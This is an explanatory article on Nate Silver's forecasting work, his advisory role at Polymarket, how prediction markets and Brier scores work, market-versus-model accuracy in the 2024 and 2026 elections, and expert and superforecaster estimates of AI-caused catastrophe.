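# Nate Silver on prediction markets, Polymarket and forecasting AI

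## Nate Silver, how prediction markets work, and his role at Polymarket

Nate Silver, born in 1978, is an American statistician and writer best known for forecasting US elections. He worked on baseball statistics and made his living from online poker until 2006, when Congress cut off the payment processing that poker sites relied on. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), Silver recalled following the 2006 midterms because he wanted the people behind the law to lose their seats. In 2008 he founded FiveThirtyEight "just on a lark". The site weighted polls by each pollster's reliability and used them to calculate probabilities for every race. Its forecasts picked the winner in 49 of 50 states in 2008 and in all 50 in 2012. The site moved to the New York Times and then to Disney, which let Silver go during layoffs in 2023. Disney kept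 the FiveThirtyEight name and Silver kept his forecasting model, according to Outside the Beltway's *Nate Silver Under Fire*, a September 2024 blog post. He now publishes Silver Bulletin, a subscription newsletter of forecasts and essays, and his model for the 2026 midterms is called FLIPR. His 2024 book *On the Edge* is about people who take calculated risks for a living, from poker players to venture capitalists, and also discusses AI.

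In July 2024 Silver became an adviser to Polymarket, which along with its rival Kalshi is one of the two best-known prediction markets.

### How a prediction market works

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on specified events. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO share does the reverse. The price of a YES share corresponds to a predicted probability, according to Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026).

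Suppose a YES share costs 70 cents. A buyer who gives the event a probability p expects to get back p dollars per share, so the expected gain is p − 0.70, which is positive only if p is above 70%. Someone who thinks the chance is lower does better buying NO at 30 cents. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so people read 70 cents as "about 70%".

The YES and NO prices add up to a dollar because the exchange issues the shares in pairs, with one dollar backing each pair. If one trader bids 70 cents for YES and another bids 30 cents for NO, the exchange can hold the combined dollar and issue one share to each. Whoever turns out to be right collects the dollar, so the traders are betting against each other rather than against the exchange.

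Suppose a new trader thinks the true chance is 80%. She buys the YES shares on offer at 70 cents, expecting to make ten cents on each. When those run out, she buys the next cheapest at 71 cents, then at 72, and so on until the price reaches 80 cents or she runs out of money. How far she moves the price depends on liquidity, which is how much people can trade without changing the price much. An order that moves the price by ten cents in an obscure market might not visibly move it in a market on a presidential election.

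Polymarket traders and Silver's FLIPR model disagreed in this way on the day of the 2026 midterms. Forster (2026), in *Nate Silver Reveals 'Insane' Pattern in Final Election Forecasts*, reported that the traders gave Nevada's Republican governor an 81% chance of losing, while FLIPR put it at just over 50%. Anyone who fully trusted FLIPR could have bought a contract on him winning for about 19 cents and valued it at nearly 50. But Silver suggested that the traders were already pricing in early-vote data, which his model did not have, so the low price may have reflected better information rather than a bargain.

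A share's price only roughly matches the event's probability, because fees reduce small gains and a long wait ties up money. If an event is certain to happen a year from now, a trader who can earn 4% interest elsewhere still won't pay much more than 96 cents for a YES share, unless the exchange pays interest too. The price therefore stays below 100%.

Every contract is settled under its resolution criteria, the written rules that define the event and usually name the source that determines the outcome. Polymarket's original exchange, which runs on cryptocurrency, has long used an outside system called UMA to decide outcomes. A proposer puts down a deposit and submits an outcome. If nobody challenges it within a set period, typically two hours, the outcome stands and each winning share can be redeemed for $1. A challenger must also put down a deposit, and repeated challenges send the question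 to a vote of people who hold UMA's token. The loser of the dispute forfeits their deposit. A trader can therefore predict an event correctly and still lose money if the wording of the criteria, or the voters' interpretation of it, favors the other side.

### Calibration and the Brier score

One forecast can't show whether a forecaster is any good, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. The usual test is calibration, which means that across many forecasts, events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. The polling analyst G. Elliott Morris, who ran FiveThirtyEight after Silver, interviewed the economist Rajiv Sethi about this. In *Everything you wanted to know about prediction markets, with Rajiv Sethi*, Morris (2026) listed as a takeaway that markets are well calibrated but aren't a one-for-one substitute for statistical forecasters.

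Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The Brier score accounts for this. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. By Forster's account, Polymarket's price gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance on the day of Brazil's 2026 presidential election. Lula won, so that forecast scored about 0.64.

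Averaged over many events, the score also rewards honesty. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term reflects uncertainty the forecaster can't remove, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 80%, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while exaggerating to 95% gives about 0.18. Always saying 50% gives 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for a forecaster with no skill on yes-or-no questions.

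### The appointment

Polymarket (2024) announced on July 16 that Silver was joining its advisory board. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a former chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), was already a member. The CFTC regulates US derivatives and had fined Polymarket two years earlier. The Hill's *Nate Silver joins prediction market Polymarket as advisor* called the board an "oversight board", which seems to be a mistake. The company's announcement did not give Silver any authority over how the exchange ran or settled its markets.

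The press release described a role that was partly promotional. In it, Silver said he was excited to help "bring Polymarket to a broader audience" and praised the exchange's trading as more robust and efficient than that of earlier markets. Polymarket's founder and chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said Silver's guidance would help improve the product. In Axios' *Nate Silver joins prediction market startup as more people bet on news* (2024), Silver gave a more general reason: "Probabilities really matter when you're trying to make plans." His example was the Democrats' decision, not yet made, on whether to keep Joe Biden on the ticket. He also expected investors to use these markets to judge political risk to their businesses. He would keep writing his newsletter while in the role.

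Polymarket was then a four-year-old startup that had raised $70 million in venture capital. Axios reported more than $400 million of trades on it so far in 2024, including $8 million on the day of the first presidential debate. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Hires Nate Silver After Taking in $265M of Bets* (2024) reported $265 million of bets on the presidential election alone. The company did not yet charge a trading fee. Officially, it had no US users. A vice president told Axios that all the trading was happening outside the country and that a regulated American product might come soon.

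### What Silver has disclosed

Silver has disclosed the tie repeatedly. Days after the announcement, he told the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he now consulted for Polymarket. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he called himself a consultant for the company and added, "I do have a conflict of interest to disclose." He then immediately cited the odds on the new pope as an example of Polymarket and Kalshi doing badly.

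Silver (2025) gave his fullest statement in *SBSQ #26* in November 2025, when a reader asked whether prediction markets would replace polls. He answered that he wore "a few different hats" and had "complicated — indeed, conflicted" thoughts. As an adviser to Polymarket, he was happy about the attention markets were getting, and as a journalist, he liked seeing the public exposed to probabilities. But as someone who analyzes polls and builds models, he strongly disagreed that markets could replace polls.

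That seems to be the last time Silver publicly described the role as current. It is unconfirmed whether he still held it in late 2026, since neither he nor Polymarket appears to have announced its end or renewal. His public comments from 2026 don't settle the matter, and they don't read as promotional. In an August post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that people should stop treating prediction markets "as magic", and he said they didn't belong in models. On November 3 he was posting comparisons of FLIPR with Polymarket's prices and marveling at how well they agreed. Forster wrote up those comparisons for the Daily Beast without mentioning that Silver had ever advised the company, so a disclosure in a newsletter would have done little for readers who saw the numbers in that story.

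The terms are not public. Neither the company's release nor the Axios report gives a fee or says whether Silver received shares or options. The form of payment matters for judging his conflict of interest. A flat consulting fee would give him a modest reason to keep the company happy, whereas equity would give him a direct stake in how widely people trust and use prediction markets, a subject he writes about.

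### The complaint about Peter Thiel

The loudest criticism came in September 2024, after Silver's model had moved toward Donald Trump, giving him a 63.8% chance of winning the Electoral College in one update. Founders Fund, the venture firm of Peter Thiel, a billionaire and longtime backer of Republican candidates, had invested in Polymarket. Stuart Stevens, a Republican consultant who supported Kamala Harris, wrote in a post reported by Raw Story: "Polymarket is Peter Thiel's creation. @NateSilver538 is being paid by Peter Thiel." The singer and actor Bette Midler said Silver's predictions were "bought by Peter Thiel". A writer for the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, did not take up Midler's wider complaint but saw "a kernel of truth" in the claim about Thiel, since Polymarket paid Silver and had taken Thiel's money.

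Stevens was wrong about the first half of the claim, because Coplan founded Polymarket and Thiel's firm invested later. The second half, that Thiel pays Silver, is an exaggeration, since the company that pays Silver is one Thiel's fund has invested in. Stevens also didn't explain how an investor's wishes would affect an election model.

Adam Silverman, a blogger on national security, wrote a thread linking Russian influence operations, Thiel's investment, Silver's new job and the change in his forecast. He thought the aim was to demoralize Democratic voters and bring about the "normalization of Polymarket as a legit political forecaster". Outside the Beltway quoted the thread at length but called the evidence "thin", because it showed only that one event had followed another. It also pointed out that a wildly wrong forecast would probably end Silver's career as an oddsmaker.

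Silverman had a better point about secrecy. Silver's model is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun it to check that the numbers follow from the polls. The political scientist Rachel Bitecofer called this "unethical in terms of research standards". Outside the Beltway replied that Silver sells forecasts for a living and can't be expected to give the model away. That is partly fair, but because the model is closed and the fee is undisclosed, readers have to rely on trust. They can still score the forecasts afterward, since a Brier score requires only the published probability and the result.

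According to Outside the Beltway's summary, Silver defended his forecast but did not address the money. He argued that he was applying a model with a long record and that his critics were underrating both the Republican advantage in the Electoral College and Harris's decline in swing-state polls. Polymarket's CEO, Coplan, denied that Thiel or Founders Fund influenced the company and described Polymarket as a neutral source of data, according to Derrick's *Polymarket CEO rebuffs partisan claims from New York Times*.

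Later events don't fit the accusation well. By election day in 2024, Silver's forecast was close to 50-50, while Polymarket's traders had favored Trump for weeks. If he had been bending his model to suit the company or its investor, his forecast would presumably have been closer to the market's. In 2026, FLIPR gave the Democrats an 80% chance of taking the Senate. Silver has acknowledged a milder conflict of interest, which this evidence doesn't rule out. He could be forecasting honestly and still have a reason to keep mentioning Polymarket's numbers.

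### Polymarket in late 2026

Polymarket is much larger than it was in 2024. Its US exchange alone recorded about $14.77 billion in notional volume in October 2026, according to a related headline listed in EconoTimes' *Nate Silver's Paid Post Puts Prediction Markets Alongside Polls and Models* (2026). That is about 37 times what the whole platform traded in the first half of 2024. The comparison is loose, because notional volume usually counts every contract at its full $1 payout, even if the buyer paid ten cents. The growth in revenue is harder to discount. Polymarket charged no fee in 2024, and in November 2026 it gave CNBC an annualized revenue estimate above $1.8 billion.

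Polymarket's legal position has also reversed. In January 2022 the CFTC (2022) fined it $1.4 million for offering event contracts without registering as an exchange, and ordered it to wind down the markets that broke the law. The agency counted more than 900 markets on the site over the period in question, and reduced the penalty because the company had cooperated. American customers came back through a separate exchange, QCX, which now does business as Polymarket US. On July 9, 2025 the CFTC designated QCX as a contract market, the license that a US futures exchange needs. The original terms kept brokers from handling customers' trades. The CFTC's *Amended Order of Designation* (2025), signed that November, changed this, and Polymarket (2025) announced that Americans could now reach its market through intermediaries.

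Polymarket US is a federally licensed exchange, but state gambling regulators have been fighting the prediction market companies, and by September 2026 the CFTC was suing states over the issue (Moore, 2026, *Trump's CFTC Is Suing States for Kalshi and Polymarket*). The CFTC had also reportedly opened a new investigation of Polymarket that summer (PYMNTS, 2026, *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction Markets*). In a proposed class action that reached federal court in Washington in September, a resident of the city accuses the company of paying influencers to stage fake winning trades on sham sites, allegedly to get around a settlement that barred Polymarket from advertising to Americans (Law360, *Polymarket Accused Of Using Fake Wins To Woo US Users*).

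## Silver's case for prediction markets, and the objections

Silver used to be skeptical of election markets. *How Prediction Markets Beat Polls*, a review of the 2020 presidential election in the newsletter Arpitrage, remarked that he took "a dim view of markets" and compared FiveThirtyEight's state forecasts with prices on PredictIt, an American exchange. FiveThirtyEight had Joe Biden ahead in North Carolina, Florida and Georgia, while PredictIt's traders favored Trump in all three. Biden carried only Georgia, so the traders called two of the three states correctly and FiveThirtyEight one. *2020 election prediction markets versus polling modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called such comparisons far too generous to the markets.

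Prices after the vote were harder to defend. Johnson recalled in *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* that people could still make money betting on Biden weeks after Trump had clearly lost. This was partly because PredictIt capped each trader's stake at $850 per contract. Someone who found a share selling for 80 cents but worth 85 could expect to make about $53 before fees, which doesn't pay for much research. With a million dollars at stake, they could expect to make about $62,500 from the same error. Traders did badly again in 2022. They expected a Republican wave that never came, while the polls were very accurate on average, according to *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

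Silver now thinks the big exchanges have enough liquidity for fairly efficient prices. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that until the last couple of years prediction markets didn't have enough money in them to interest institutional traders, and that now they might, especially for smaller firms.

The evidence that more money makes prices more accurate is mixed. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) examined Kalshi and Polymarket contracts from January 2024 to March 2026. Heavily traded contracts were more accurate among those that lasted 90 days or more, which made up about a quarter of the sample. Among shorter contracts, trading volume had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy. The article's author suspects that entertaining topics attract badly informed traders, or that a few people placing large bets account for much of the volume.

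### Why Silver finds prices useful

Silver's most general argument, which he gave Axios in 2024, is that people need probabilities to make plans. He also values the markets' speed. Before publishing a story on tariffs, for example, he checks Polymarket for price jumps, because a jump would mean that something big had happened since he last read the news. Traders can also be ahead of the experts. In June 2025, according to Asterisk, many Middle East specialists dismissed the idea that Trump would strike Iran's nuclear program, while market prices implied a 58% chance of strikes that week; it later emerged that seven stealth bombers were already on their way.

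His third argument is about accountability. In his newsletter, Silver wrote that journalism is full of predictions phrased so vaguely that pundits can later explain away the wrong ones. No result can prove a columnist wrong for writing that a candidate "could well win", but a columnist who says 70% every time can be scored after a few dozen elections. Silver thinks the public can handle such numbers, since people seem to understand a 70% chance of rain. He thinks they have had more practice with weather forecasts, and that journalists are often the ones who garble a probability.

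### The limits he concedes

Silver has warned that trust in markets can become circular, because somebody still has to supply real information. In August 2026 The Breakdown's *Thursday Links*, a financial newsletter, summarized his account of how this happens. Journalists call someone the front-runner, traders bid up the price, journalists see the price and write more confidently, and traders bid it up again. The day before Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, Kalshi's traders gave Abdul El-Sayed a 97% chance of winning and almost no chance of winning by less than three points. He won by less than one point. Silver argued that polls of congressional primaries are often "wildly" inaccurate, and the prices did not reflect that.

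He therefore thinks prediction markets tend to overprice favorites, the reverse of the usual pattern in betting, where people overpay for long shots. But long shots can be overpriced too. The Columbia post criticized markets in 2022 for consistently giving extremely unlikely events unrealistically high probabilities, and one of Silver's examples fits that criticism. Traders put New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, at 7% to win the Democratic presidential nomination. Mamdani was born in Uganda to parents who weren't American citizens, so he can't become president, and a party is very unlikely to nominate him. Betting against him earns 7 cents on a 93-cent stake and ties up the money until 2028, so few people bother to correct the price.

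Prediction markets are also weak at forecasting one-off events. In May 2025 traders gave Robert Prevost about a 1% chance of becoming pope, and the cardinals elected him as Leo XIV. (On ChinaTalk Silver called him "Cardinal Ratzinger", evidently a slip, since Joseph Ratzinger became pope in 2005.) Silver said that papal elections are rare and the conclave doesn't leak, so traders had neither a track record nor inside information. When the white smoke appeared quickly, they reasonably guessed that the cardinals had settled on an obvious name, and bid up the favorites. He called political elections "more regularizable".

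### What one result can show

Elections are therefore the fairest test of Silver's case, and the 2024 election established the markets' reputation. Economist Writing Every Day's *Big Win for Prediction Markets* (2024) noted with approval that before any polls closed, traders gave Trump about a 60% chance, while many models put the race near 50-50. Because Trump won, a single forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16 and one of 50% gets 0.25, where lower is better.

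That gap is weak evidence of skill, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*. He had been 90% sure that the forecasters who gave Trump a 50% chance were right and that Polymarket, at 60%, was wrong. A Trump win was only 1.2 times as likely if the true chance was 60% rather than 50%, so it should have lowered his confidence only to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 88%. Many people nonetheless took the election as a vindication of Polymarket.

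Silver's defense was that a near-even forecast can still describe the result well. In *The model exactly predicted the most likely election map*, Silver (2024) argued that the model's real contribution is estimating how far polls miss and how those misses are correlated between states. If polls overstate one candidate by two points in Wisconsin, they probably overstate that candidate in Michigan too, so close states tend to go to the same candidate. This is a fair point about the map, but it doesn't help decide whether 50% or 60% was the better forecast.

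A wrong forecast is more informative when it was confident. On the day of Brazil's election in October 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance, and Lula won with 51.8% of the vote. An imaginary forecaster who gave each candidate 50% would have rated Lula's victory two and a half times as likely as Polymarket's traders did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor the imaginary forecaster by about 71 to 29, which is a real shift but far from proof that the forecaster is better.

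Two months earlier, traders on both exchanges had given Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. She lost to David Crowley by less than half a percentage point, as Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*. Polymarket deleted a post boasting of her odds. "5% is not 0%," wrote Kalshi's co-founder, Luana Lopes Lara. That's correct, but a company could say it after any miss, so judging the odds requires counting how often 5% outcomes occur. Polls had also wrongly pointed to an easy Hong win, and the traders seem to have relied on them too confidently.

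That week, on August 13, Silver published a subscriber-only post, "Prediction markets aren't magic", which grew out of a conversation with the podcaster Galen Druke about Wisconsin, models, polls and markets, according to EconoTimes. There is a good reason for his view that market prices don't belong in election models. If traders read FLIPR and FLIPR used their prices, each forecast would partly reflect the other, and their agreement would no longer mean much.

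Listing the misses isn't a fair test either, because people remember upsets more than expected results. Grigera Naón added two misses from earlier in the year, a Los Angeles mayoral candidate and a Kentucky congressman who each lost after trading at around 75%. A fair test also has to include the races the favorite won, and the midterms provided hundreds of those.

### The 2026 midterms

Markets and models largely agreed before the midterms. Forster quoted Silver as saying that FLIPR and Polymarket were only three points apart in the average state. Traders were more optimistic about Democrats in Alaska and Missouri, and less optimistic in Iowa, Kansas and Maine, where polls have missed before, so they weren't simply copying FLIPR. But several political scientists told Croucher (2026), in *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*, that market prices largely reflect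 the polls. If so, a systematic polling error would have skewed both the market prices and Silver's forecasts.

It didn't happen. Democrats took both chambers of Congress, as Miller (2026) reported in *Balance of power latest*. The most detailed early scoring came from a competitor, G. Elliott Morris, who now runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, put the Democrats at 255 to 260 House seats, won or projected, and graded the final forecasts:

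| Forecaster | Democrats win House | Brier score | Democrats win Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin (FLIPR) | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

These scores favor whichever forecast was most confident in the Democrats. If Republicans had held the Senate, FLIPR would have scored 0.67 and Polymarket 0.58, reversing the ranking. Morris also reported that his Senate forecast beat both markets on all 95 days from August 1, but all 95 comparisons depend on the result of one election. The Columbia post had made the same point about individual races in 2022, noting that their errors are so closely correlated that a national election is in some ways a single data point.

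Individual seats still provide more data than two chambers do. In *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, McClure (2026) compared the forecasts from the day before the election in 415 House districts. Polymarket's Brier score was 0.0249 and FLIPR's was 0.0285. McClure resampled the districts 100,000 times to estimate how much the gap might vary by chance. The gap was about 1.5 standard errors in Polymarket's favor, which McClure called "not decisive". Even that figure may be too high, because resampling districts one at a time treats them as independent. The two scores were practically identical in 289 of the 415 districts, and the three biggest gaps were all in North Carolina.

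The New York Times also found that markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the race, but became more accurate than those forecasts as Election Day neared and the polling became outdated, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, conceded that markets were better on individual races in the final days. This late advantage fits McClure's result and Silver's early-vote explanation for the gap in Nevada.

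Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, announced that ordinary people had beaten "the elites", since market favorites had won 479 of the first 487 races, or 98%. But that figure means little without the prices. If those favorites traded at an average of 98 cents, the traders were about right, but if the average was 90, they underestimated the favorites' chances. Most House seats are also so safe that their winners are easy to predict.

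*Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* (Boniello, 2026) quotes Silver's reply, which began "Give me a break". He wrote that polls and models had shown the direction and traders had been smart enough to trust them, but that the better models "were more confident about the outcome than the markets" and got there sooner. Morris's numbers on control of Congress support him. Silver's complaint that traders are overconfident was about primaries with little polling, whereas the midterms had plenty. Perhaps traders don't adjust enough for how good the polls are, which makes them too sure in primaries and not sure enough in general elections.

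### Forecasting as bookmaking

Some critics object to forecasting itself, even when the forecasts score well for accuracy. *The Bookmaker* (Weatherby and Recht, 2024) treats Silver's election forecasting as a form of bookmaking. The objection has force because nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to check that a candidate's chance really was 63.8%. The number therefore works like a betting line, which is useful to someone with money on the outcome but not much use to a voter. It also doesn't explain why people support a candidate or what that candidate would do in office.

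In *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market*, Recht (2026) extends the argument to the exchanges. In 2008, two dozen scholars asked US regulators to allow prediction markets, promising that the markets would help businesses and governments make better decisions. Recht sees the markets that followed as legalized gambling.

The best reply is that a betting line can contain a lot of information. Silver said on Conversations with Tyler that the better sportsbooks post an early line and take modest bets from anybody, including experts. The experts bet against its mistakes, the bookmaker corrects it, and by game time the line is accurate enough for the bookmaker to accept much larger bets. Many retail sportsbooks instead restrict customers who win (six or seven of New York's nine had limited Silver) and copy their lines from bookmakers who don't. An exchange has less reason to turn winners away, because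 its traders bet against one another. Anyone can also check how accurate the probabilities are by scoring several hundred of them, though nobody can verify a single one.

This answers the charge that the odds are uninformative, but it doesn't show that they're good for voters. In Columbia Journalism Review's *A bet is not a poll*, one critic called it "incredibly irresponsible" for the media to accept market prices wholesale as true probabilities. The economist Rajiv Sethi and Morris discussed whether prominent odds, which CNN is now under contract to show, might depress turnout among the underdog's supporters, a question researchers have barely studied.

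### What a price leaves out

Sethi and Morris raised the more practical objection that a price comes without an explanation. Silver can trace a three-point move in FLIPR to a new poll or to the economic data, but a three-point move on Polymarket may come from a poll, a rumor or one rich trader, and he can't tell which from the price alone. That makes the price less useful to a journalist trying to explain a race.

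Traders also depend on polls. Some commission their own, as a French trader who bet heavily on the 2024 election did. Sethi expects that prices would become more volatile and less accurate if public polling became scarce. This is probably the strongest argument for Silver's view that markets can't replace polls, since market prices would get worse if news organizations relied on them instead of paying for surveys.

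But markets can keep producing forecasts when models can't. After Biden left the 2024 race, forecasters needed weeks to rebuild their models around a new nominee, while traders continued to quote odds. The columnist Matthew Yglesias takes a middle position. In *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* (2026), he likes markets as a gut check on whether the polls are believable, but doesn't think they add much to the polls.

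### What people actually trade

Supporters of prediction markets promised foresight about public affairs, but most of the money is bet on other things. Asterisk put sports at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together at over 80% of Polymarket's. The author judged only 6,797 of about 194,000 contracts potentially useful to anyone besides the bettors. Even as the exchanges boomed, monthly trading in those contracts fell from a peak of $534 million around the 2024 election to about $466 million, and their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025.

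Some of the useful contracts also duplicate other sources. Among those meant to help people interpret economic news, 85% of the volume was on US interest rates, which futures markets already forecast. Health questions got little attention. Early Kalshi contracts on COVID averaged $8,000 in trades, and one put the chance of a surge in German cases at 3% a week before the surge arrived with the Omicron variant.

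The author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with prediction markets, but is also a longtime enthusiast for the markets and built Google's current internal one. The article credits the exchanges where they do well. It counts 2,821 contracts on risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion traded, and finds demand for them from shipping companies, energy traders and the press. It also rates the tariff contracts as accurate and useful. The objection therefore weakens the hope that gamblers who come for football will stay to forecast epidemics, though the author allows that this may just take longer. It doesn't apply to Silver's habit of checking Polymarket for breaking news.

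### Insider trading

Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, raised the problem of insider trading with Silver. He said an aide to Senator Susan Collins who knows how she will vote could make ten times a year's salary in a minute. Silver replied that insiders are often less well informed than they think, because they live in a bubble. When Schneider pointed out that the trader might be the person making the decision, Silver didn't deny it. He said that with billions of people online and money to be made, some will find a way, and that this will continue until security improves. He doubted that Polymarket had more insider trading than sports betting or the stock market, and said outsiders often mistake an odd betting pattern for a leak.

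Some economists would go further and welcome the insiders, since their trades make the price more accurate. But the people on the other side of those trades lose money, and if they expect to keep losing they will stop trading, which reduces the liquidity that Silver's case depends on. His comparison with stocks also leaves out the worst version of the problem, which is that an official who can bet on a decision has a reason to change it, and other bettors can tamper with whatever settles the contract. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, lists suspected insider trading on military operations, manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the year's scandals.

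Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, would remove the motive for abuse by replacing real money with play money. He says an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved the claim that these markets need real money to work. Play money would remove most of the reward for leaking a secret or tampering with a thermometer, but it would also remove the profits that Silver expects to attract professional traders.

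## Whether markets and forecasters can put a probability on AI catastrophe

People who worry about AI often ask each other for a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2024, host Rob Wiblin summarized Silver's estimate in *On the Edge* as 2 to 20%, and Silver did not correct him. In January 2025, Silver said his estimate was in line with an expert consensus of 5 to 10%.

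People define doom differently, and Silver uses the term loosely. He told Wiblin that some people's p(doom) includes futures in which humans survive but "basically give up agency", while AIs and a few chief executives make 90% of the decisions. He said this worried him "quite a bit too". Two people who expect the same things to happen might therefore give probabilities of 3% and 10%, if one counts only extinction and the other also counts loss of control.

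The deadline matters as much as the definition. In the same interview, Silver said the philosopher Toby Ord gives civilization a one-in-six chance of destroying itself every decade, but Ord's estimate was for a century. At one in six per decade, the chance over a century would be 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%.

Silver's tone has since become more alarmed. In 2024 he thought it would be selfish for people in rich countries to stop AI progress for decades, though he could accept a shorter pause. On November 24, 2026, Silver (2026) shared a newsletter passage calling the situation "increasingly unhinged". He found it "insane" that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs were racing toward self-improving AI without a confident plan to control it. The passage doesn't include a new probability. Someone could hold that view whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 20%, since either would be an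 extraordinary risk for a company to take on everyone's behalf.

### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to get such numbers from forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-founded the institute, had used earlier tournaments to identify "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. The 169 participants in the new tournament were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general.

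Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The organizers couldn't check forecasts about 2100 in 2022, so they offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' answers.

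The median forecasts for 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the tournament's results, were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | about 0.4% | about 3% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, but both thought it was more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or an engineered pathogen. The superforecasters gave extinction by nuclear war a 0.074% chance and extinction by an engineered pathogen a 0.01% chance.

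Months of argument changed few minds, and some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another doubted that people could discuss such complicated questions well in comment threads. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

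The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement treats human extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. People who already thought the danger was real may have been more willing to spend months discussing it.

### Why Silver sides with the experts

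Wiblin asked Silver about this gap, quoting the figures as 0.2% and 2%, which are lower than the tournament's but in a similar ratio. Silver said he would probably go with the AI experts. He said insiders usually have more information but reason worse, because they have never studied forecasting and may have incentives to see things a certain way. He thought AI experts were an exception. Many know the rationalist community, a network of people who study cognitive biases, so he gave them credit for correcting their own biases and then adding technical knowledge.

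Wiblin objected that some people become AI experts because they already fear AI. Silver agreed that this was a problem with surveying only people who work on AI risk. He pointed to a broader survey, led by the researcher Katja Grace, that included engineers at AI labs. As he remembered it, some medians in that survey reached 5 or 10%. Those figures are much closer to his own estimate than the tournament's, where even the experts gave AI extinction only about 3%.

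Earlier in the interview, when asked how he would fund AI safety, Silver worried about "groupthink" and wanted teams with more outsiders, including anthropologists, linguists and religious believers. That worry is hard to reconcile with his trust in the experts. If the field is prone to groupthink, knowing the names of the biases may not protect the experts from it. But the superforecasters' advantage is also doubtful on AI catastrophe, because they earned their reputation on short-range questions where they could learn from their mistakes.

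### What short-run accuracy can settle

The institute later checked the tournament's short-run forecasts against events. In one notable miss, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025. That forecast has a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible.

As with Brazil's election, a confident miss counts against a forecaster more than a hesitant one. Silver gave Wiblin an extreme example from 2016. FiveThirtyEight had given Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning and another model had given him about 0.1%, so his win favored FiveThirtyEight's forecast by about 290 to one. By the same measure, if a hypothetical forecaster had given the Olympiad result a 20% chance, it would favor that forecast over the superforecasters' by nearly nine to one.

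But that is evidence about how fast AI improves, and a person can expect rapid progress without expecting extinction. The tournament's results make the connection look weak. The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so scoring those indicators won't do much to separate the two groups. They disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do once it existed, and about how much to trust detailed arguments over the fact that predicted apocalypses haven't happened.

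There is no useful way to score the extinction forecasts themselves. Nobody could score them after an extinction, and humanity's survival to 2100 would barely separate the two groups. The superforecasters put the chance of survival at 99.6% and the experts put it at 97%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to 1, after a wait of more than 70 years.

The institute therefore used a substitute test, which was how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. The best performers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. That is mildly reassuring, although predicting colleagues' views is a different skill from forecasting AI.

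### Doubts about the numbers themselves

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so such figures could be too high or too low.

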